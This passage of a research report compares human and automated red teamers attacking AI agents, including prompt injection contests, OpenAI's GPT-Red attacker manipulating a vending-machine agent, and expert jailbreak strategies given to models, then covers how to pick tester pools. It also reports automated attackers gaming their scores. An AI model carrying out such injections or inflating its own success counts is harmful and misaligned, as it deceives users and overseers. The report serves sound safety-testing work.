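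The forecast also allows only 25 attempts per request. Against a target that scores 95%, the formula predicts that the 89.8% tester would succeed on 11% of requests. If every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, each attempt would have about a 0.45% chance of success, and 200 attempts per request would succeed on about 60% of requests. The real figure would be lower, because some requests may be almost impossible however many attempts the tester makes. Still, the 50 busiest contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection contest averaged about 4,800 attempts each, so a forecast for 25 attempts doesn't show what a determined person can do.

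It is also unclear how much of the trend comes from the targets' capability. Developers have improved safety training while making models more capable, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them to refuse, but later Llama models returned to the trend. In the clearest case of people struggling, safeguards also mattered more than capability. Anthropic's bug bounty testers had little success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers, but a sample of their queries worked far more often when Anthropic replayed it without the classifiers.

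The study is good evidence that known jailbreaking methods work less well on more capable models when the number of attempts is small. Human testers will probably find newer models harder to jailbreak too. But a developer can't use the formula to predict when human testers will stop being useful, because its input for a human is a guess.

### A crowd against a search program

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants against a program in the 2025 study that broke 12 published defences. The program searched for prompt injections by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, while another model graded how close each new version came to succeeding. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time.

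The human figure combines the work of more than 500 people, so it doesn't show that even the best contestant was better than the program. If each person had only a 1% chance of breaking a given scenario, about 117 of them would together match the program's 69%, and 500 would almost certainly break it. Nasr and colleagues warn that such comparisons are also difficult because open contests attract many beginners, some people may submit the same thing repeatedly, and a human attempt costs far more than an automated one.

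In some ways, the contestants had the harder job. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. When the program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer. To earn points, contestants also had to let the agent finish the user's original task, while the program only had to achieve the attacker's goal.

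The prizes also affected what contestants did. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, which anyone could take over by finding a shorter one. Cutting a working attack from 100 tokens to 50 would add only 50 points, while breaking another challenge would add nearly 5,000. Contestants therefore had reason to break as many challenges as possible for points and to shorten working attacks for the $200 prizes.

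The organisers wanted the length penalty to encourage new ideas, but it probably also produced many shortened copies of old ones, so contestants' hundreds of working attacks can't be counted as hundreds of separate ideas. The penalty gave contestants a reason not to submit longer attacks that might have worked more reliably.

Trimming may help explain an odd pattern in the success rates. Contestants attacked the same scenario with and without each defence. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off and on.

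| Defence | Reasoning off: undefended → defended | Reasoning on: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| MELON (runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions) | 2.7% → 0.3% | 5.0% → 2.1% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | 4.4% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 12.0% |
| PromptGuard (a filter for injected instructions) | 9.3% → 23.8% | 4.7% → 7.8% |
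| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28.8% → 43.7% | 10.7% → 21.4% |

In five of the eight comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. A likely explanation is that contestants found an attack on one version of a challenge, then submitted it repeatedly on the other version while making it shorter. This would give them a high success rate without their finding anything new. The defences are unlikely to have made the agent so much weaker.

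Results from the same contest suggest caution in applying the capability-gap formula to prompt injection. In the one scenario that included both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks on the undefended agents succeeded about twice as often against Pro (5.8%) as against Flash (2.7%). With reasoning on, the rates were 11.1% for Pro and 5.0% for Flash. A stronger agent may be better at recognising a planted instruction, but it may also be better at carrying one out when that takes several steps. This is only one scenario, and contestants decided how often to attack each model, but it shows that a more capable target isn't always harder to attack.

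### What GPT-Red was compared with

The search program failed in nearly a third of the cases where the crowd succeeded. By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger automated attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*.

OpenAI trained an attacker from its GPT-5.5 model by self-play, the method that produced KataGo. In each round, the attacker received a goal, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data, and one place to write, such as a single search result. It could try drafts on the target and revise them based on what the target did before submitting a final attack. The attacker earned a reward if the attack worked, while the defending models, which were learning at the same time, earned a reward for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for this as for the same stage of training its recent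 GPT-5 models.

The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks when it trained against a single defender, but it learned to look for each defender's particular weakness when it trained against many. An early version found attacks against each of nine models, but these often failed when the researchers tried them on the other eight. A human tester with the same results would show tester transfer without much attack transfer.

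Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. Wallace's team replaced the contestants' attacks with new ones written by GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, targeting GPT-5.1, one of the models in that contest. GPT-5.5's attacks worked about as well as the human ones when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target first, and better when it could practise. GPT-Red's attacks worked best, and much better than the human ones.

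The human results in the comparison seem to come from attacks that contestants wrote during the contest. Nobody appears to have asked people to attack GPT-5.1 again under GPT-Red's generous conditions. GPT-Red could practise on the target before submitting anything, using a tool that can also return the probabilities of the target's words. It had also trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, which may have included GPT-5.1 itself. Contestants could see a target's responses but didn't know which model it was.

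The human figure is also an average. If it covers attacks from all kinds of contestants, it includes many people who weren't very good. GPT-Red may be better than the average contestant and still worse than the best ones. An organiser choosing a few testers needs to know how it compares with the best.

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red also found at least one kind of attack that the researchers believed was new at the time, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. Contestants in the 2025 contest had successfully used the same general technique, so it isn't clear who found it first. But a program can evidently find such an attack by practising, without a person supplying the idea.

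In the first of two other tests, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios. They could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what they had learned from one to another. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 got stuck and GPT-Red kept making progress. Panfilov and colleagues had listed this kind of learning across tasks as a human strength that their automated attackers lacked.

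The second test used a real target, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers reran the human attacks from the earlier contest on GPT-5.6, none worked, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts when it wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario. A developer who had tested GPT-5.6 only with the saved human attacks would have concluded that it was completely secure in these scenarios.

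Nasr and colleagues had warned about this weakness of fixed tests, and little can be learned from it about human skill. Human testers who were free to study GPT-5.6 and write new attacks might do better or worse than GPT-Red. They might have an advantage because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and could be better prepared for that style of attack than for human ones.

GPT-Red's lead is also limited to the kind of task in the comparison. OpenAI has given it less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. The result comes from OpenAI, which built both the attacker and the target, and outsiders would need access to GPT-Red to repeat it.

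### Giving models an expert's strategies

People can also contribute by passing on what they know to a program. At Scale AI, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, using language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as attackers. Each attacker tried to get a target to comply with 200 harmful requests, reviewing its failures after each conversation. It first had up to ten rounds to try its own ideas. If it failed, it received eight strategies from experienced red teamers in turn, with up to ten rounds for each.

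The best attacking model succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o, about the same as expert human testers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to break. The best attacking model succeeded on 60.5% of requests against it, a lower rate than the strongest of the other methods compared, which included human testers.

The experts' strategies helped attackers more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o, where they had less room to improve. With the strategies, even models that don't reason before answering became strong attackers. This looks like a successful transfer of method from human experts to AI models.

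But the attackers used the strategies only after their own attempts had failed, so they also got up to 80 extra rounds, which may explain some of the improvement. Kritz and colleagues found little further benefit beyond ten rounds, which suggests that simply continuing wouldn't have helped much. However, the attacker's memory of its failures was also cleared before each new strategy, and a fresh start might help with any strategy, including one the attacker generated itself. A fairer test would have given a second group of attackers the same number of rounds and fresh starts without the experts' advice.

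Kritz and colleagues discourage readers from using their results to compare models with people, and prefer to compare the models with each other. In one of those comparisons, models attacked copies of themselves, and the success rate rose over about a year of new releases from all three companies. The capability-gap formula doesn't predict this rise, because the gap in a self-attack is always zero and the predicted success rate is therefore the same for every model. The models' ability to attack may have improved faster than their ability to resist. Newer models may also just have been more willing to attack, because these attackers, unlike those in the 600 pairings, still had their safety training and sometimes refused.

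### What people still contribute

There is no longer good evidence that people are better than programs at one common task, writing a text prompt injection when someone else has chosen the goal and where to put it, and the attacker can practise on the target. In a 2025 contest, a crowd beat a search program at this, but GPT-Red has since outperformed the contest's human attacks. Comparing GPT-Red with the best contestants under equal conditions could still change that conclusion. People have no advantage in persistence, since a program can make far more attempts. Models can now adapt to a target's answers too. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model succeeded more often when it could read each response and revise its attack than when it made the same number of separate attempts.

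In all of these studies, people made most of the decisions about what to attack. OpenAI's researchers decided what GPT-Red could edit and what counted as a success, and the comparison used scenarios written for a human contest. A program that is excellent at writing planted emails may never find that the agent also reads calendar invitations if nobody has let it edit them. None of the studies tested whether a model could choose the scenarios just as well, so they don't show that people are needed for this work.

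Understanding the defence also helped. The search program that Nasr and colleagues used broke MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details. For their other attacks, the researchers wrote a separate scoring method for each defence. A future automated attacker might read a description of a defence and plan its own attack, but here people did much of the preparation.

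People also had to check the results, because automated attackers sometimes learn to raise their score without achieving the goal. One attacker in the same study raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Kritz and colleagues had a similar problem when their attackers graded their own attempts and overcounted successes, so the researchers used separate models for grading.

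The evidence on jailbreaks that take a whole conversation is older and more favourable to people. Scale AI's testers clearly beat automated methods at these in 2024, and their strategies appeared to help models in 2025. But by then the best models already matched experts against GPT-4o. GPT-Red has had relatively little training on such attacks, and human testers may still have an advantage there, but showing this would require a new comparison with current attackers and targets.

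## How should a pool be put together?

An organiser who admits the highest scorers on a qualifier gets strong individuals, but they may all find the same flaws. A developer mainly needs coverage, the chance that at least one tester in the pool finds a given flaw. Someone with a modest average score can add a lot to coverage by finding flaws the others miss.

### Why the two best testers can be the wrong pair

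Let *d*₁ be the chance that the first tester finds a particular flaw, *d*₂ the second tester's chance, and so on up to tester *n*. If they work independently, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_n)$$

Suppose a system has two flaws, X and Y. Tester A has a 0.7 chance of finding X and a 0.1 chance of finding Y. For Tester B, the chances are 0.1 and 0.5. A has the higher average (0.40 against 0.30), so a ranking by total score would put testers like A first.

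| Pair | Coverage of X | Coverage of Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two testers like A | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| One A and one B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Two testers like B | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The mixed pair does best because a second tester like A mostly finds X again. But two testers like A are better if X would do more than twice as much damage as Y.

An organiser who knew only the averages would choose the wrong pair. The formula would give 0.64 for two testers like A (0.40 and 0.40) and 0.58 for the mixed pair (0.40 and 0.30), although the mixed pair is actually better. Choosing a pool therefore requires each applicant's results for each kind of flaw, which a leaderboard with one number per person doesn't include.

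A group can find flaws that even its best member misses. In an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, described by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), people reviewed a sample of code for seven security flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the participants had a 95% chance of finding all seven between them.

### When testers share methods

The formula overstates coverage if testers tend to miss the same things. Two independent testers who each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw will find it 75% of the time between them. If both rely on one method, which either works on this system or doesn't, coverage stays at 50%. In general, if both have chance *d* and their results have correlation *ρ*, coverage is

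$$1-(1-d)^2-\rho\,d(1-d)$$

With *d* at 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 gives 60%.

The loss can be much greater in a larger pool. If twenty testers work independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 88% of the time. If they instead form four groups of five, and everyone in a group succeeds or fails together, the pool is only as good as four independent testers and that figure falls to 34%.

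Rice, Sherrets and Prins, in *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, recommend teams of 15 to 25 people. If each tester independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, a team of that size has a 79% to 93% chance of finding it. If each tester's chance is 1%, the team's chance is only 14% to 22%.

Sharing methods can still be worthwhile, because people learn from each other. Suppose A teaches B how to find X and B teaches A how to find Y, so that each now has a 0.7 chance of finding X and a 0.5 chance of finding Y. If their results remain independent, average coverage rises from 0.64 to 0.83. If they always succeed or fail together, it falls to 0.60. In this example, sharing helps as long as the correlation between their results stays below about 0.83.

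The example leaves out methods that testers never invent because they have borrowed one that seems good enough. The jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed swapped techniques constantly, so a pool from one online community may use less varied methods than its members' backgrounds suggest. Testers could work alone first and compare notes later, which would give the organiser their separate ideas as well as the benefits of sharing.

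### Stars and crowds in bug bounties

Bug bounties for ordinary software provide field evidence of how finds are distributed among participants, or hunters. Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014), in *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, analysed 16,446 reports from 3,254 hunters on Wooyun, a Chinese site for disclosing website flaws. According to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, 191 of those hunters averaged 43 reports each and the other 3,063 averaged three, so each group found about half the flaws.

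The top 191 hunters mostly specialised in two common kinds of flaw, and their finds were slightly more severe on average. The larger group found more of the less common kinds, such as errors in a site's logic. So a pool of only the top hunters would have had gaps, but it would have been far easier to run, since each of them found as many flaws as 16 of the others combined. Wooyun's hunters worked mainly for prestige and could choose any website, so their specialities may reflect what they enjoyed as much as what they could find.

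Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne. Within a programme, some hunters found far more flaws than others, but even the most productive found a limited number (about 40 according to the text, about 400 according to the chart caption). A programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.14 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues concluded that each person has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of flaws that those skills can uncover. They advised organisers to focus on recruiting newcomers instead of keeping hunters who had already done well.

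The figure of 2.14 only weakly supports that advice. Under the coverage formula, doubling the number of hunters on one system can at most double the number of different flaws they find. A larger increase means that hunters helped each other or, more likely, that the programmes with more hunters also had more flaws.

Hunters may also stop because searching no longer pays. Maillart and colleagues estimated that a hunter's expected earnings from a programme fall with each find, which gives hunters a reason to move to a newer one. They also noted that higher rewards would have no effect if hunters had reached a hard limit on what they could find.

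*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test of this. It studied Google's main programme before and after July 2024, when Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. In the six months after the change, the programme received three more bugs a month in the highest-impact tier. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month.

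Veterans, meaning anyone who had reported to the programme before the change, were a main source of the increase in high-value bugs, so they hadn't run out of flaws to find. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive. Something else could have caused the increase, though two Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant rise. The increase was also only three bugs a month for six months, and 18 bugs is a small number to divide between veterans and newcomers.

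The Google results support keeping proven testers in the pool, while Wooyun's support including other people too. Neither study measures how much each person adds to coverage. Wang and colleagues combined duplicate reports into one bug, so their counts don't show whether someone else would have found a veteran's bug a week later. Bounties also reward people for finding any serious fault, so they don't measure targeted adversarial ability.

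### Specialists or generalists

Maillart and colleagues distinguish hunters who know one organisation's software from those who know one kind of flaw that occurs in many products. Knowledge of one organisation's software is close to system-specific skill. Knowledge of one kind of flaw covers few failures but should help against many targets, so it is probably more useful if the same pool will test several products.

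*Diversity or Concentration?* reports that most hunters concentrate on fewer than five programmes and earn most of their bounties from them. This doesn't show which hunters an organiser should choose, because concentrating on a few programmes may just be a sensible way to earn a living.

Whether specialists are better than generalists depends on whether the organiser can list the important failures in advance. Suppose there are five known kinds of failure and room for five testers. Each generalist has a 20% chance of finding any kind. Each specialist has a 60% chance of finding one kind and a 10% chance of finding any other, so both types average 20% across the five known kinds. Five generalists together have a 67% chance of finding each known kind, while five specialists, one per kind, have a 74% chance. If the system also has a sixth kind of failure that nobody listed, the generalists have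 a 67% chance of finding it and the specialists only 41%.

In six AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, handpicked subject experts explored risks in more detail than crowds did. But the experts also had fewer limits on their time, and some could use versions of the model without safeguards, so their knowledge may not explain the extra detail.

### A standing pool or fresh recruits

With a standing pool, the organiser doesn't have to repeat background checks, and the members already know the product. The organiser also has some idea of what each member can find, which helps in interpreting a test where they find nothing.

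That knowledge is lost when testers leave, and turnover seems hard to avoid. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) notes that older bounty programmes struggle to keep enough hunters. On the Open Bug Bounty platform, about 19% of hunters had disclosed just one flaw, according to *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018). Organisers have to invite more replacements than they need, since fewer than half of those invited to Anthropic's bug bounty became active. At that rate, an organiser who wants 20 active testers has to invite about 44 people, any of whom could leak a confidential model.

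A veteran who searches the same system again may repeat the methods that failed the first time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system has a flaw, and a tester has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the tester finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 33%. If a second, independent tester also finds nothing, it falls to 20%. If the first tester repeats the same methods instead, it could stay at 33%.

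One of HackerOne's AI exercises also slowed after a fast start. Rice and colleagues report that 18 testers produced 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and over 100 in two weeks, or about six a day after the first day. This is a company's account of its own service, and the slowdown may just mean that the testers had already found the easy flaws. If so, adding a few new testers halfway through might help more than giving the original team extra days.

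Hiring the best performers permanently could also discourage others. Uber designed its 2016 bug bounty programme partly to identify people it could hire. Maillart and colleagues suspected that hunters with no hope of a job would lose interest. They don't have data on this, but the same could happen in AI contests that advertise jobs as well as prizes.

Keeping a core of veterans and replacing some of the other testers each round seems a reasonable compromise. The bounty studies support having both veterans and newcomers, but they don't show how many of each to include.

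### One qualifier or several

Spreading a trial over several systems measures general skill more reliably than spending the same time on one. It also gives the organiser a better chance of seeing which kinds of failure each applicant misses. A trial on one system may be enough if the pool will test only later versions of the same product.

Luck can make similar applicants look complementary. Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of achieving any of ten goals. On average, each will achieve four goals, and fewer than two of those will be the same. An organiser might admit both for their apparently different strengths, although they are interchangeable. Pairs chosen for unusually good combined results will also tend to do worse later, because of regression to the mean. A good qualifier needs several goals for each kind of failure, so that one lucky success doesn't count as a speciality.

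### Testers who resemble the attackers

Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers ask whether testers' resources mirror those of the adversary. The answer should depend on the exercise's purpose. If a developer wants to know whether anyone will find a flaw, a small group of typical attackers can be very misleading. Suppose 5,000 typical attackers each have a one in a thousand chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Twenty testers of the same ability would find the flaw only 2% of the time, while five strong testers with a 20% chance each would find it 67% of the time.

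Testers should be skilled at the kind of attack the organiser is worried about. CSET gives the example of a bank that fears con artists but tests its vault with lockpicks. An organiser worried about people who plant instructions in documents should look for the best available testers at planting them, even if those testers have little else in common with the attackers.

Testers' resemblance to ordinary users matters more if the aim is to estimate how often those users will run into failures. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), grouped conversations from three red-teaming exercises by topic, along with real conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% or less of those from each exercise. The grouping may partly reflect writing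 style, and many of the users who flagged conversations probably weren't attacking the system. Still, strong attackers may seldom test topics where ordinary users often have trouble.

### Matching testers to the people harmed

An organiser testing for prejudice might expect members of the targeted group to write better attacks, since they know the stereotypes from experience. Weidinger and colleagues tested this with 225 people, who had 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. For each conversation, the researchers assigned a rule to make the chatbot break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. By design, half the attacks on each group came from its own members.

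Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29%. When breaking any rule counted, the figures were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Matching the raters to the targeted group made more difference. Raters from that group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other raters. (The main text gives 30% for the other raters, but the tables give 38% or 39%.) The difference was clearest for hate speech, at 50% compared with 41%.

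On this evidence, matching the judges matters more than matching the attackers. But the detailed instructions may have limited what members could contribute, and all the participants lived in the US and worked in English. Weidinger and colleagues also expected members' attacks to be more like those of real abusers, and a success rate doesn't measure that similarity.

The instructions helped determine what testers worked on. Gender and racial stereotypes were the most common themes in STAR, as the organisers intended. In an earlier contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where the instructions were more open, testers often tried to obtain passwords and personal data. The two exercises differed in other ways, but assigning topics looks like a good way to keep testers in a varied pool from duplicating each other's work.

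### Exposure to harmful material

Some testers spend their working hours getting a model to produce abuse or descriptions of violence. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, cite research in which repeated exposure to such material harmed content moderators and crowdworkers. They argue that testers may face similar harm, but don't measure it. Unlike moderators, who usually review what others have written, testers have to provoke the material themselves. This might make the work more distressing, or less so because testers have more control.

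STAR told some testers that they could beg, threaten or trick the chatbot, and that this might feel uncomfortable. In a voluntary survey, about a third of the participants reported anxiety and a sixth reported depression. The figures don't show that the work caused either, but an organiser who recruits from the public should expect some testers to be vulnerable already.

Weidinger and colleagues gave people rest breaks and ways to opt out, and paid them by the hour so that they had no incentive to rush. Rice and colleagues recommend explicit consent, regular mental-health support and breaks between assessments. These are sensible precautions, although neither source reports how well they worked. Another way to reduce exposure is to avoid asking people to write abuse about their own group, since the STAR results show no clear gain in attack success from doing this.

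Exposure could also drive testers away. If those most affected by the material leave, the pool may lose the people best at recognising serious harm. Rotating testers between subjects would reduce each person's exposure but give them less time to become good at any one subject. An automated attacker could take over some of the repetitive attempts, though people would still have to check a sample of the results.

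### A selection procedure

In the list below, "tested" means that someone measured a step's effect in practice, though not necessarily on an AI system. "Reasoned" means that the step follows from arithmetic or argument.

1. List the failures that matter and how much damage each would do. Decide whether the aim is to learn if anyone can cause them or how often ordinary users will meet them. (Reasoned.)
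2. Recruit through several routes, at least one of them open to everyone, and invite about twice as many people as needed. (Partly tested. Wooyun's less productive hunters found more of the rarer flaws, and the number to invite comes from one Anthropic programme.)
3. Check trustworthiness and subject knowledge separately from attacking skill. (Reasoned.)
4. Give all applicants the same trial on at least two different kinds of system, with several goals for each kind of failure. (Reasoned. Easy tasks predicted success on a harder one in HackerOne's contest with Hack The Box, but that was within a single contest.)
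5. Admit the strongest applicant first, then whoever adds most to the pool's coverage, giving more weight to the worst failures. Fill a few places by lottery from the remaining applicants, to learn whether the trial predicts later success. (Reasoned.)
6. Assign most of the topics, and leave some time for testers to explore freely. (Partly tested. STAR's assigned topics directed testers as intended, but the free time is reasoned.)
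7. Have testers work alone first, then let them share methods. (Reasoned.)
8. When a failure would harm a particular group, have members of that group judge the results. (Tested in STAR, where it changed the ratings.)
9. Pay for people's time, with a bonus for serious flaws. Get their consent to see harmful material, and let them take breaks or refuse a topic. (Partly tested. Higher rewards were followed by more serious finds at Google, but the protections are reasoned from other kinds of work.)
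10. After each round, keep the testers who found what others missed and replace some of the rest. Repeat the trial when the next target is a different kind of system. (Reasoned, with some support from the bounty studies for mixing veterans and newcomers.)
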